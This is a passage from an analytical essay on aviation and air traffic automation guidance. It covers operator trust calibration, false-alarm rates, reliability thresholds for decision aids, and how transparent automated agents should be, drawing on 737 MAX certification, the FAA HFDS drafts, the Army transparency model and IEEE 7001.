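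Timing is at least as important. The accidents in the 2013 review happened before July 2009, mostly to aircraft that had entered service long before Europe adopted 25.1302 in 2007, so the review cannot show whether that rule works. Airliners stay in service for decades, and the working group thought comprehensive changes to standardise existing equipment might be unrealistic. The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s design, and Boeing applied to certify it in 2012, a year before the American 25.1302 took effect. Applicants normally must meet the rules in force when they apply, so the rule would not automatically have covered the MAX.

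### Did certification miss the whole by checking the parts?

The MAX is the clearest case of this. A sensor failure, a shaking column, disagreeing instruments and a moving stabiliser were each manageable alone, but the assessment never tested pilots on all of them at once. The 2013 working group had already warned that tightly integrated systems made it harder to test every combination of failures, and that crews might be facing more failures for which they had no checklist. It had also found that some companies had added equipment to existing cockpits without fully understanding how it would affect the other systems.

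The response to Nagoya had a similar gap. The 1996 team recommended a review of autopilots that might put an aircraft into a dangerous state, and the FAA used the results in a revised rule on autopilots and related systems in 2006. But MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. In both cases the automation trimmed the aircraft against the pilots' inputs, nose up at Nagoya while they pushed down and nose down on the MAX while they pulled up. A review of everything that could move the stabiliser would have had a better chance of catching both faults.

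### Did training carry what design should have?

In a 2011 Boeing survey that the working group cites, 61 per cent of airline pilots reported repeated difficulty with the flight management system during their first six months on an aircraft type, and only 25 per cent said their training had prepared them adequately. Better training would help, but airlines had already spent years emphasising mode awareness, and the working group found the errors across age groups and cultures. It concluded that training could not eliminate them.

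Starting with training makes sense because an airline can change a course in months, while a manufacturer may need years to redesign and recertify a cockpit. Relying on training becomes a problem when the redesign never follows, or when the training is missing, as it was for MCAS.

### More flights and fewer accidents

The 1996 FAA team was concerned partly because air traffic was growing. The accident rate for commercial jets had stayed at 2 to 3 per million departures for twenty years, while annual departures had risen from about 8 million to over 15 million. At a constant rate of 2.5 accidents per million departures, annual accidents would rise from 20 to nearly 40.

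By 2013 the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been, partly because of automation. The working group says that terrain warning systems and approaches with vertical guidance have together greatly reduced the risk of flying into the ground. It also cites the 2009 ditching of a US Airways A320 in the Hudson River, in which an automatic limit on the aircraft's angle to the airflow helped the crew. Engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much automation contributed.

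These gains can raise the share of accidents that involve mode errors, even if mode errors are no more frequent than before. For example, if terrain warnings prevent one kind of crash, other causes account for a larger share of the accidents that remain. The reviews therefore show that known faults persisted, but they cannot show that the guidance failed to reduce them. The remaining faults are also harder to remove because, as the working group pointed out, it is difficult to justify the cost of further safety changes when accidents are so rare.

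## Why have the guidelines not settled how much an operator should trust automation?

Overconfident pilots contributed to about a quarter of the accidents in the 2013 review. The airline in the Strasbourg crash had trusted automation too little, declining a ground proximity warning system partly because early versions gave so many false alarms. Guidance has to prevent both mistakes, but advice that prevents one can encourage the other.

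One HFDS rule, "Increasing user trust in automation", recommends that automation be reliable, predictable, robust, familiar and useful. In its discussion of the rule in the 2003 edition, the FAA warns that higher trust is not always better, because complacent users may overlook the automation's errors. A designer who follows the rule well may therefore make users more likely to miss errors.

The chapter also requires automation to provide accurate and reliable information, and the FAA's discussion again notes a drawback, which is that users may watch consistently reliable automation less carefully. Designers need a way to keep users alert without making the system less reliable, and neither entry suggests one.

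### What happened to the six trust rules

The 2016 edition has six rules under "User acceptance and trust". In the 2021 draft, Cardosi and colleagues broke up the group.

| Rule in the 2016 edition | Place in the 2021 draft |
|---|---|
| Increase trust through reliable, robust, familiar and useful performance | No new number |
| Train users to calibrate their trust | Set aside for future guidance on training |
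| Make the automation available when users need it | No new number |
| Do not interfere with the user's tasks | General design rule, still a requirement |
| Provide accurate and reliable information | General design rule, still a requirement |
| Minimise changes to users' ways of thinking and working | No new number |

The three rules without a new number are not in the lists of moved rules either, so Cardosi and colleagues apparently dropped them. Dropping the first removes the contradiction, but the draft contains no other advice on how much trust a designer should aim for. It keeps the requirement for reliable information but not the warning about complacency.

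Trust now comes up mainly in discussions of decision aids. Users need to know when an aid is more and less reliable, and what information it lacks. For example, a controller who doesn't know that an aid ignores the weather may think it more capable than it is.

Training would have to address what the guidelines leave unsettled. Cardosi and colleagues also deferred to the training guidance the rules on teaching users when to question automation and how to avoid relying on it too much. Training can help, but years of emphasis on mode awareness did not eliminate mode errors, and there is little reason to expect training on trust to work better.

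### Calibration, resolution and specificity

John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They described three ways trust can match or fail to match a system. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Specificity is whether the person's trust varies between parts of a system and from one moment to another.

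Suppose a conflict aid is right in 95 per cent of conflicts between cruising aircraft but only 60 per cent of those that involve a climb. If 85 per cent of conflicts are between cruising aircraft, the aid is right roughly 90 per cent of the time overall. A controller who expects it to be right 90 per cent of the time is well calibrated on average. But her trust has poor resolution, because she trusts the aid slightly too little with cruising aircraft and far too much with climbing ones.

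Lee and See wanted designers to tell operators how the automation has performed, how it works, and what it was designed for. The maker of this aid could show its record for climbing and cruising aircraft separately, use a method simple enough to explain, and state which kinds of traffic it was built to handle. This is more useful than a rule to increase trust, because it gives the operator reasons to trust the aid less in some situations.

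Designers also can't calibrate a controller's trust to the automation's success rate until someone has measured that rate, and new systems have short track records. Cardosi and colleagues added Lee and See's paper to the references for their draft, but none of the draft's rules cites it.

### EUROCONTROL's advice for air traffic systems

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, published non-binding guidance on trust a year before Lee and See's paper. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, reviewed the research on trust and drew up 22 points for people developing air traffic management tools. Several are practical instructions:

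- Tell controllers why, and under what conditions, a tool is likely to make errors.
- Test whether they understand the tool, because a few days of training do not guarantee it.
- Make the tool reasonably reliable before using it in a simulation.
- Prepare both the system and the controllers for failures, which are often more frequent when a system is new.

Experiments on combat identification support the first point. University students did better with an automated aid when researchers told them the conditions in which it was likely to err.

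Kelly and colleagues write that the aim of training is not to "make the controllers trust the system", and that training should sometimes teach them not to trust it. But they also present their guidelines as a way to foster trust, partly because of what happened in a European trial. Planning controllers in the trial used a tool to route a climbing aircraft safely in front of another, but the controllers who had to carry out such plans did not trust them and watched the aircraft closely. The trial failed to show the expected gain in traffic capacity, and the researchers partly blamed mistrust of the tools. An organisation that buys a tool to handle more traffic benefits only if its controllers check less, so it has a reason to prefer more trust even when the right amount is uncertain.

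The guidelines are less certain about how trust recovers. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers' trust in a tool is hard to regain once lost, and one of four controllers interviewed for another project said that a tool would never be trustworthy again after failing. But in a laboratory model by John Lee and Neville Moray, only the one or two most recent experiences affected trust during a session. In another experiment, fault-free performance restored trust that earlier faults had damaged. The laboratory participants ran simulated industrial processes and were not responsible for aircraft, so their trust may have recovered more easily than a working controller's would. Four interviews are also weak evidence, so the guidelines would be safer if they left open how quickly trust recovers.

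Controllers can also accept a tool that makes frequent errors. They have come to rely on short-term conflict alert, which warns them that two aircraft are about to come too close, even though they have often dealt with the problem before the warning comes. Kelly and colleagues argue that people trust an imperfect tool if they understand its limits and can see its benefits. This is plausible, but designers cannot use it to predict how many unnecessary alerts controllers will tolerate.

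### Why most alarms can be false

The HFDS recommends keeping false alarms infrequent enough that users don't come to mistrust the system. It gives no figure, and even a good detector can produce enough false alarms to cause mistrust when the event it detects is rare. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical alarm over 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real conflicts.

| | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
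|---|---|---|
| Share of real conflicts detected | 99% | 90% |
| Share of harmless cases that cause an alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 99 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Conflicts missed | 1 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 9% | 47% |

If p is the share of cases that are real, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

Share of alarms that are true = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

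Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if the sensitive setting caught every conflict, that share would be only about 9 per cent, because the 99,900 harmless cases produce nearly all the alarms. For 90 per cent of alarms to be true at the quiet setting's detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

The quiet setting produces 899 fewer false alarms than the sensitive one but misses nine more conflicts, or about one extra miss for every 100 false alarms avoided. If controllers responded perfectly to every alarm, the sensitive setting would be better whenever a missed conflict did more harm than about 100 false alarms, as it plausibly would when the conflict could end in a collision.

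But controllers do not respond perfectly to an alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven. If a controller dismissed just 10 of the 99 true alarms, she would act on 89 conflicts, one fewer than if she responded to all 90 true alarms at the quiet setting. She might dismiss some true alarms at the quiet setting too, because more than half of the alarms there are still false. The best setting therefore depends on how people respond to each, which the designer has to test.

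The evidence is mixed on whether misses or false alarms damage trust more. The FAA warns that users ignore or switch off alarms that are usually false. However, in a small air traffic simulation that Kelly and colleagues describe, controllers reported less trust after an aid missed a conflict than after it gave a false alarm. This may be because a miss can have worse consequences. A single miss may well damage trust more than a single false alarm, but an alarm for rare events can produce hundreds of false alarms for every miss.

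The FAA also recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the event being detected is rare. This is sensible because a controller who expects most alarms to be false is less likely to decide after the first few that the device is broken, though she may still not respond to the next one.

### Reliable automation and missed failures

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested whether steady reliability makes people worse at catching failures. Volunteers used a simple flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, either high or low, and alternated between high and low for others.

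After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose automation varied in reliability. In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not. The problem therefore came from having other work to do, as pilots and controllers nearly always do.

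Moray objected to calling these operators complacent. An operator with several things to watch can look at each only some of the time, and it is rational to look less often at the one that rarely fails. If a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and the operator looks every 30 seconds, he will catch only a third of such faults, even if 30 seconds is the best interval given his other tasks. On this view, a missed fault alone does not show complacency, and a researcher would need to show that the operator looked less often than he should have.

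The objection is right about the word, but the result is just as important to designers. The group whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures, so people could evidently do better on the same tasks. Whether they should have watched more depends on the consequences of missing a failure, and in the laboratory there were none. In a cockpit, a missed failure could lead to the loss of an aircraft, so operators may need to check more often than would be efficient. Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Parasuraman later accepted this but left open how often operators should check.

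Designers can't vary the automation's reliability as a remedy, because that would mean deliberately adding failures to a system people depend on. The HFDS recommends periods of manual control instead. Moray's analysis suggests using alarms to signal the automation's failures, so that catching them doesn't depend on where the operator is looking. Such alarms would have to be more reliable than the automation they monitor and give few false alarms, which is hard to achieve when the automation rarely fails.

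### The 70 per cent rule

In their 2021 draft, Cardosi and colleagues propose that a decision aid should give the user a recommendation if it is at least 70 per cent reliable. They took the rule from a 2019 FAA handbook, and the research behind it compares people's performance with and without imperfect aids.

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) combined data from 20 studies and found that performance improved steadily as an automated aid became more reliable. An aid that was less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than none. The confidence interval was 14 percentage points, which probably means a range of 56 to 84 per cent. Rein and colleagues (2013) used 34 results from 12 studies and put this threshold at 67 per cent, with a likely range of 55 to 75. They doubted that a single figure would suit every kind of task.

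Seventy per cent is thus an estimate of the point where an aid stops doing harm, which makes it a poor target for designers. An aid that just meets it might not help the controller, even after the FAA has paid for it and trained people to use it.

Elsewhere in the same report, in proposals for guidance on human-automation teaming, Cardosi and colleagues write that a tool should be correct 75 per cent of the time, rather than 70, before anyone can expect better performance. They cite Rein and colleagues, whose range ends at 75. The two figures are compatible if 70 is a best guess at the break-even point and 75 is a more cautious threshold, but the report doesn't explain this. A designer whose aid is correct 72 per cent of the time would get opposite answers from the two figures.

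The draft also does not specify what must be 70 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues measured reliability as the share of all cases the automation got right. By that measure, the sensitive conflict alarm in the earlier example is 99 per cent reliable, because it correctly stays silent in nearly all the harmless cases. It passes even though 91 per cent of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would score 99.9 per cent. If the rule instead means that 70 per cent of the recommendations must be right, both settings in the table fail. That measure is more useful for rare events, but the studies did not establish a 70 per cent threshold for it.

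The guidelines also conflict over busy periods. According to the discussion under the 70 per cent rule, imperfect alerts help most when workload is high. Another rule requires recommendations given at high workload to be "few and highly reliable", because busy people depend on them more. Both claims could be true, since a busy controller gains most from good advice but has the least time to catch bad advice. The average result may therefore improve while the worst errors become more likely.

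Much of the evidence also comes from aids that had the same information as the user. But a conflict aid may have wind data that the controller has not seen, which could lower the threshold because the aid adds something new. It may also lack a pilot's request that she has just heard, which could raise the threshold.

Cardosi and colleagues also make a better-founded recommendation, in material set aside for guidance on operational testing. They want tests of decision aids to examine how users respond when the aid has the accuracy and false-alarm rate expected in service. A project that did this would learn whether its own aid helps, without needing a general threshold.

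### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Sometimes an operator has no time to consider whether to trust the automation. Inagaki argued that the automation must then have the authority to act. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, which the US Air Force began to field in 2014, has this authority. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

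Its developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and would get annoyed and switch off a system that kept interrupting them. It therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. As with the quiet setting of the conflict alarm, the developers accepted some missed events in return for very few false alarms.

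In May 2016 the system recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. By 2023 it had saved more than ten pilots. These recoveries are strong evidence that it works, since an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot is unlikely to recover otherwise.

They are weaker evidence about calibrated trust, because the F-16 system requires so little of it. The pilot only has to leave the system switched on, without evaluating advice or deciding when to rely on it. When a conflict aid proposes a turn, the controller has to judge whether to accept it, which takes much more calibrated trust. The F-16 system is therefore a good model for emergency protection, where the right action is simple and the system can wait until the last moment to act, but a poor model for aids whose advice the operator has to judge.

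Nhut Ho and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early service. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, partly because it had saved lives, but kept a healthy scepticism. Ho and colleagues also found that the display that shows a recovery approaching could change how pilots flew. They might pull up sooner, or fly closer to the limit because the display showed exactly where it was. Flight data, rather than interviews, would be needed to measure how common either response was.

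### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by asking operators about it. Lee and Moray asked for a single score from 1 to 10. A questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) has twelve statements, some of which describe the system as deceptive or underhanded. Kelly and colleagues thought such words could make controllers suspicious of a tool they had not doubted. They preferred a scale by Madsen and Gregor (2000), which has 25 statements about reliability, competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment.

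A questionnaire can measure how much trust a person reports, but whether that amount is right depends on how well the system performs. In one of the faith items, users rate how strongly they agree that they feel certain the system will solve a difficult problem, even when they have no reason to expect that it can. Someone who strongly agrees gets a high trust score for trusting the system too much.

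Operators' behaviour is not a direct measure of their trust. A controller may leave a good tool switched off because she believes, perhaps correctly, that she can do better without it. She may also leave it open and ignore it. Lee and Moray found that reliance depended on operators' confidence in their own ability as well as their trust in the machine. They used both to predict when operators would take over manually, and in some cases their equation explained more than 80 per cent of the variation. Kelly and colleagues thought a similar model might work for air traffic control, but nobody had yet shown that it did.

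Anecdotal evidence from simulations suggests that controllers may also treat trust as a yes-or-no matter, using a tool only if their confidence is above a certain level. If so, a small drop in a controller's trust rating near that level could make her abandon the tool, while a larger change elsewhere might not affect her behaviour.

Even a record of what people check, such as eye-tracking data, can make them seem more careful than they were. In experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), some participants followed an automated aid's wrong advice after looking at all the readings that contradicted it. Only one of them could correctly report what the readings had indicated.

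Comparing how often people accept good and bad advice is more informative, as in the invented trial of explanations for EASA's objective. Ratings can then help explain the result, for instance by showing whether a controller rejected good advice because she distrusted the aid or because she was confident in her own plan. But such a trial takes a long time if errors are as rare as they are at work. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a controller must see about 2,000 to get 20 wrong ones, which takes more than 33 hours at one a minute.

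## Why have the guidelines not settled what automation should show about itself?

A controller may know that an aid is right 90 per cent of the time but not whether the turn it is proposing is a mistake. To judge that, she needs to see something of how the aid chose the turn. Nearly all the guidelines recommend that automation be transparent, but they define transparency differently. In some experiments, extra information even led people to accept more bad advice.

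### Three definitions

Cardosi and colleagues' 2021 draft for the HFDS has two rules on what automation should show about itself. The observability rule is that users should be able to see what an automated function is currently doing. The transparency rule is that they should be able to follow what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The transparency rule therefore covers observability, and Cardosi and colleagues cite the same 2017 paper for both rules, in which Mica Endsley dealt with the two ideas in a single guideline. The draft is also inconsistent about prediction, because its discussion of the transparency rule defines transparency as making clear what the automation is doing and why, but not what it will do next. A supplier could use that definition to argue that its display doesn't need to show the next step.

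The US Army's model comes from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An agent here is software that proposes or takes actions with some independence. Its interface is transparent if the operator can comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model has three levels of information:

1. what the agent is doing now, its goals and the action it proposes
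2. its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account
3. the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in that prediction

Chen and colleagues adapted the levels of the Army model from the three steps in Endsley's account of situation awareness, which are perceiving, understanding and projecting. Each of Endsley's steps depends on the one before, but a designer using the Army model can leave a level out, because an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

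The third definition comes from the engineering association IEEE. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of its transparency standard for autonomous systems. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action to someone, in a form that means something to that person. The information can come from the system or from its designers, so a manual counts. The draft covers five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It has a separate scale for each, because a person who lives with a robot and an engineer who repairs it need to know different things. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard, IEEE 7001-2021, also has five levels for each audience. In shortened form, the draft's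 levels for robots include these:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the scene before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
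| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The standard is easier to apply than the HFDS rule, which requires somebody to decide whether users understand. Under the standard, an assessor only has to check whether each feature is present. But a feature can be present and useless, and the minimum is very low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for one audience, so a drone with only a manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues recognise this problem and consider it misleading to call a system compliant without giving its level for each audience.

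### One drone route, three displays

In an invented example, a remote pilot is supervising a drone that is carrying blood to a clinic. A thunderstorm has moved across the drone's route, and an automated aid recommends flying around the storm to the east, over a ridge. The pilot has 40 seconds to accept before the drone reaches the turning point. If she does nothing, the drone will land in a nearby field.

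| Guidance | What the pilot would have |
|---|---|
| HFDS draft, observability | The drone's present route, and a message that the aid is comparing alternatives |
| HFDS draft, transparency | Also the reason (the storm) and the next step (a right turn in 40 seconds if she accepts) |
| Army model, all three levels | The destination and proposed route; the storm, battery limit and closed airspace behind the choice; a predicted landing with 14 per cent of the battery left, and an 85 per cent chance of keeping the 10 per cent reserve |
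| IEEE draft, user levels 1 and 2 | A manual or simulation, which she studied before the flight |
| IEEE draft, user levels 3 and 4 | A way to ask why the drone made its last move, and what it would do if the wind changed |

A designer who followed the rest of the HFDS draft would add more to the display, since other rules call for a decision aid to give its rationale and degree of certainty. The display would still differ from one based on the IEEE levels for users, which don't require anything to appear on the screen until the pilot asks. The IEEE level 3 function also explains actions the drone has already taken.

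Now suppose the aid used the noon wind forecast, but the headwind over the ridge is stronger than forecast, so the drone will run out of power. The reason shown under the HFDS rule is true, since there is a storm, but it gives the pilot no cause to doubt the route. The Army display at least shows that the battery margin is thin, but its 85 per cent figure is too optimistic because it comes from the same old forecast. The pilot could find the mistake by asking about stronger wind, but would have to think of the question within 40 seconds.

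A different display would be best for a different mistake. If the aid had the clinic's old address, for example, the pilot could catch the mistake by reading the destination on the first level of the Army display, and the battery prediction would only distract her. None of the three definitions specifies which mistake the designer should prepare for.

### Experiments in which more information helped

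*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that most directly supports the Army model. Participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different amount of information about the agent in each block.

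In three of the eight missions in a block, the agent's advice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. As the displays became more transparent, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found the system more usable, with no increase in workload or response times. Chen and colleagues had expected workload to rise as operators had more to read, although they thought an agent could offset some of the increase by calculating likely outcomes.

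This is good evidence that information about a plan can help people choose between plans. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because the agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. Chen and colleagues had written two years earlier that transparency should not be expected to raise trust, since an operator who sees that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Higher trust could still be appropriate if participants had learned when to rely on the agent, but an average rating can't show whether they had.

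Participants also had a second plan to turn to if they doubted the first, but a pilot may have to work out an alternative herself. Chen and colleagues list a separate kind of error in which the operator rightly rejects the agent's advice but then makes a wrong adjustment. An explanation can show the drone pilot that the eastern route is bad without helping her find a better one. A trial that counts only acceptances and rejections would not detect this kind of error.

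*Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar results from tests of two other displays based on the model, one for infantry working with a ground robot and another for managing a team of robotic vehicles. As transparency increased, the people and agents performed better together, and participants trusted the agent more appropriately.

### When explanations made people less careful

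Julia Wright and colleagues got a less encouraging result with RoboLeader, the route-planning agent from the Army's research on groups of robots. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while watching for threats and keeping in touch with their commanders. They had limited information about the environment. In each scenario, RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of which were wrong.

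In an experiment, one group saw only the automation's suggestions, a second also saw the reason for each one, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. The second group accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the first, but wrong acceptances rose again in the third. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, linked more complacent behaviour to increased effort.

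The likely explanation is that participants could not tell from a report's age whether it was still true. Fog reported four hours earlier might or might not have cleared, and nothing on the display helped them decide. Displaying the time of the drone's old wind forecast is the obvious remedy and may still be the right one, but the pilot also needs to know how quickly forecasts go out of date over the ridge. A message such as "Forecast four hours old; ridge winds usually change within two" would give her a reason to act.

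People can wrongly accept an agent's recommendation because they didn't look at the information displayed or because they misunderstood it. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior*, Wright's team used eye movements to try to distinguish these causes. The distinction matters to designers because a more prominent display might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

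A group in Australia around Shayne Loft and Monica Tatasciore has tested transparency in a similar task, in which participants choose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission with the help of an imperfect aid. Three of the group's experiments show how much the result depends on the conditions:

- Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let participants check the aid's advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. With a more transparent aid they checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.
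- Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023), in *Do Concurrent Task Demands Impact the Benefit of Automation Transparency?*, gave some participants a second task to do at the same time. Without it, transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad. With it, transparency made them faster, more trusting and more inclined to agree with the aid.
- Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared an aid that was right 65 per cent of the time with one that was right 90 per cent of the time. Transparency made decisions faster and more accurate overall, and stopped people from rejecting too much of the less reliable aid's good advice. It did not stop them from accepting the more reliable aid's bad advice.

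The last result limits what the earlier experiments can establish. Mercado's agent was right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5 per cent, and RoboLeader was right about 66 per cent of the time. Under the HFDS draft's 70 per cent rule, neither should have offered recommendations. Errors this frequent probably keep people on guard. Aviation authorities would approve only far more reliable aids, and transparency seems to protect people least when they are checking aids that reliable.

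### What the reviews conclude

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 controlled experiments and found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent, and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. On this evidence, transparency usually helps, and fears that it must overload the operator look exaggerated. But an average over 17 experiments can hide the cases a safety rule most needs to address, in which transparency makes people accept bad advice.

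Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, examined twelve articles that mention human oversight of automated systems. Their literature search ended in November 2022, so it covers little of the newest work. They found that writers use "oversight" and "transparency" in much the same way, and proposed that transparency lets the operator understand the system, while oversight also requires the authority and means to intervene. For example, the drone pilot may know that the wind forecast is old but be unable to enter a new one if her only choices are to accept the eastern route or land in the field.

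### Time and clutter

The simplest objection to showing more is that people need time to read it. If the full Army display for the drone consisted of 120 words of text, the pilot would need about 30 seconds to read it at four words a second, leaving 10 of her 40 seconds to think. She may have less time than that if she has to recover from another task first. Saghafian and colleagues cite a 2019 review of automated driving, which found that people often need about 27 seconds to do so before they can take control. Recovery and reading would then take about 57 seconds. Drone pilots may recover faster or slower than drivers, but a designer who assumes that the pilot starts reading at once is probably too optimistic.

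Chen and colleagues recommend graphics that show abstract quantities visually, such as through the thickness of a line or the size of an icon. A display could draw the proposed route as a line that thins as the battery drains, so the pilot would see that the battery would be nearly empty beyond the ridge. Such graphics are much quicker to take in than a paragraph. They work best for quantities such as distance and power, and less well for reasons such as a closed airspace.

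In their draft, Cardosi and colleagues recommend that an aid give a short explanation first, with more detail on request, and present only the information essential to the immediate task. Both rules reduce clutter, but neither defines what is essential. The time of the wind forecast makes no difference on most days, so "essential" must also include what the operator needs when the aid is not working.

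### Uncertainty and decisiveness

The evidence on displaying uncertainty is thinner. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports tests of a display for managing unmanned vehicles. When the display showed uncertainty, people seemed to find it less usable, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase operators' trust any further. Neither result is a reason to hide uncertainty. If operators make better decisions with a display they dislike, safety should come first, although an annoyed operator may eventually switch the display off.

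Uncertainty helps only if it can change what the operator does. Suppose that losing the drone would be 20 times as bad as the delay from landing in the field. If p is the chance that the drone runs out of power on the eastern route, the pilot should accept the route only when:

20 × p < 1, so p < 5 per cent

The drone can use some of its reserve and still arrive, so an 85 per cent chance of keeping the reserve does not mean a 15 per cent chance of losing the drone. The pilot would have to convert one figure into the other in her head. It would be better to show her the chance of running out of power, along with the 5 per cent limit. The display could then show "within limit" or "over limit" most of the time, and the exact figure only when it was close to the limit. She could use this display more quickly, and it would still account for the uncertainty.

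Someone has to set the limit beforehand, but the HFDS draft has no rule about this. The draft does call for aids that predict future data to give their statistical confidence. The designer could satisfy this with the 85 per cent figure, even if that figure was wrong.

### Normal work and failures

A display that suits normal work can make failures hard to notice. In normal work, a single summary, such as a green route line, lets the drone pilot check it quickly and go back to other tasks. When something has gone wrong, she needs the separate readings behind the summary.

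The HFDS draft addresses this by recommending that the display rearrange itself according to the state of the system. Integrated displays give an overall picture, and separate components draw attention to a fault. This is sensible for faults the system can detect, such as a failed motor or a lost sensor, but it doesn't help with the old wind forecast, because the aid detects no fault and the line stays green. The agent in Mercado's experiment had the same limitation, since its mistakes came from information it did not take into account.

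The guidelines also conflict on highlighting. One rule in the draft recommends cueing the most important information so that users process it first. Endsley's guidelines, which Cardosi and colleagues reproduce in the same report, advise against automatic highlighting unless it is very reliable. If the aid highlights the storm, the pilot will look at it and may pay less attention to the ridge. Endsley's advice is safer for mistakes the system can't detect, but the draft's rule is better when the system has correctly identified what matters and the pilot has little time.

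A long period without incident is also ambiguous, because a pilot can't distinguish a quiet flight from a frozen screen. The draft recommends that an automated system give some indication during such periods that it is still monitoring. But a light that shows the software is running does not show that its data are current, so an indicator that changes only when new data arrive would be more useful.

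### Is it enough to fit the display to the task?

One could argue that transparency works as long as designers fit it to the task, so the mixed results come from bad displays and the guidelines are right to stay general. This argument has considerable merit. The 2024 review found that results varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the information, and the Army model allows for leaving out a level when time is short.

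But this reply can explain away any result, because whether a display helps or harms can always be put down to how well it fitted the task. For the reply to be useful, designers need to be able to predict which displays will fit, and the Australian experiments show why that is difficult. In the 2023 experiment on concurrent tasks, participants had the same vehicle-selection task and the same kinds of display, but when they also had other work to do, transparency stopped helping them judge advice and instead made them more likely to agree with it. Designers therefore have to consider everything else the operator is doing, much of which they don't control. For example, a fleet manager might give the drone pilot two more drones next year.

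Automated aids also become more reliable as engineers correct their common mistakes, and the improved version may need a different display from the one the designers tested. Operators can learn from the reasons on the screen when they see a wrong route every day, but they have probably stopped reading those reasons if a wrong route appears only once a year.

The reply is correct that the display should fit the task and that a general rule can't do this for the designer. But it is incomplete, because a rule can require the designer to state which task and conditions the display is meant to fit.

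### What a rule would have to specify

A rule that did this would have to specify at least who makes the decision, how much time that person has (including the time to recover from other work), and which failures the display must help them catch. The decision-maker matters because a pilot choosing a route needs different information from a technician who later asks why the drone took it.

None of the guidelines covers all three. IEEE's standard is the clearest about the audience, but its levels for users do not depend on how much time the users have. Its draft leaves the choice of level to an ethical risk assessment, which might not cover an old forecast. The Army model allows for a shortage of time and includes uncertainty, but it is a framework for designers with no pass mark. The HFDS draft requires automation to inform the user when it fails or degrades, but this covers only failures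 the system can detect. EASA comes closest to covering time, because it expects explanations to suit the situation and arrive when the user needs them, but the manufacturer still has to decide how much detail that means.

For the invented drone, a more specific rule might read:

"When the aid proposes a new route, the display shall show the remote pilot the destination, the predicted battery level at landing and whether the wind data are too old for the terrain. A pilot supervising three drones shall be able to find this information within ten seconds of looking at the display, and shall be able to reject the route, correct the data or choose another route."

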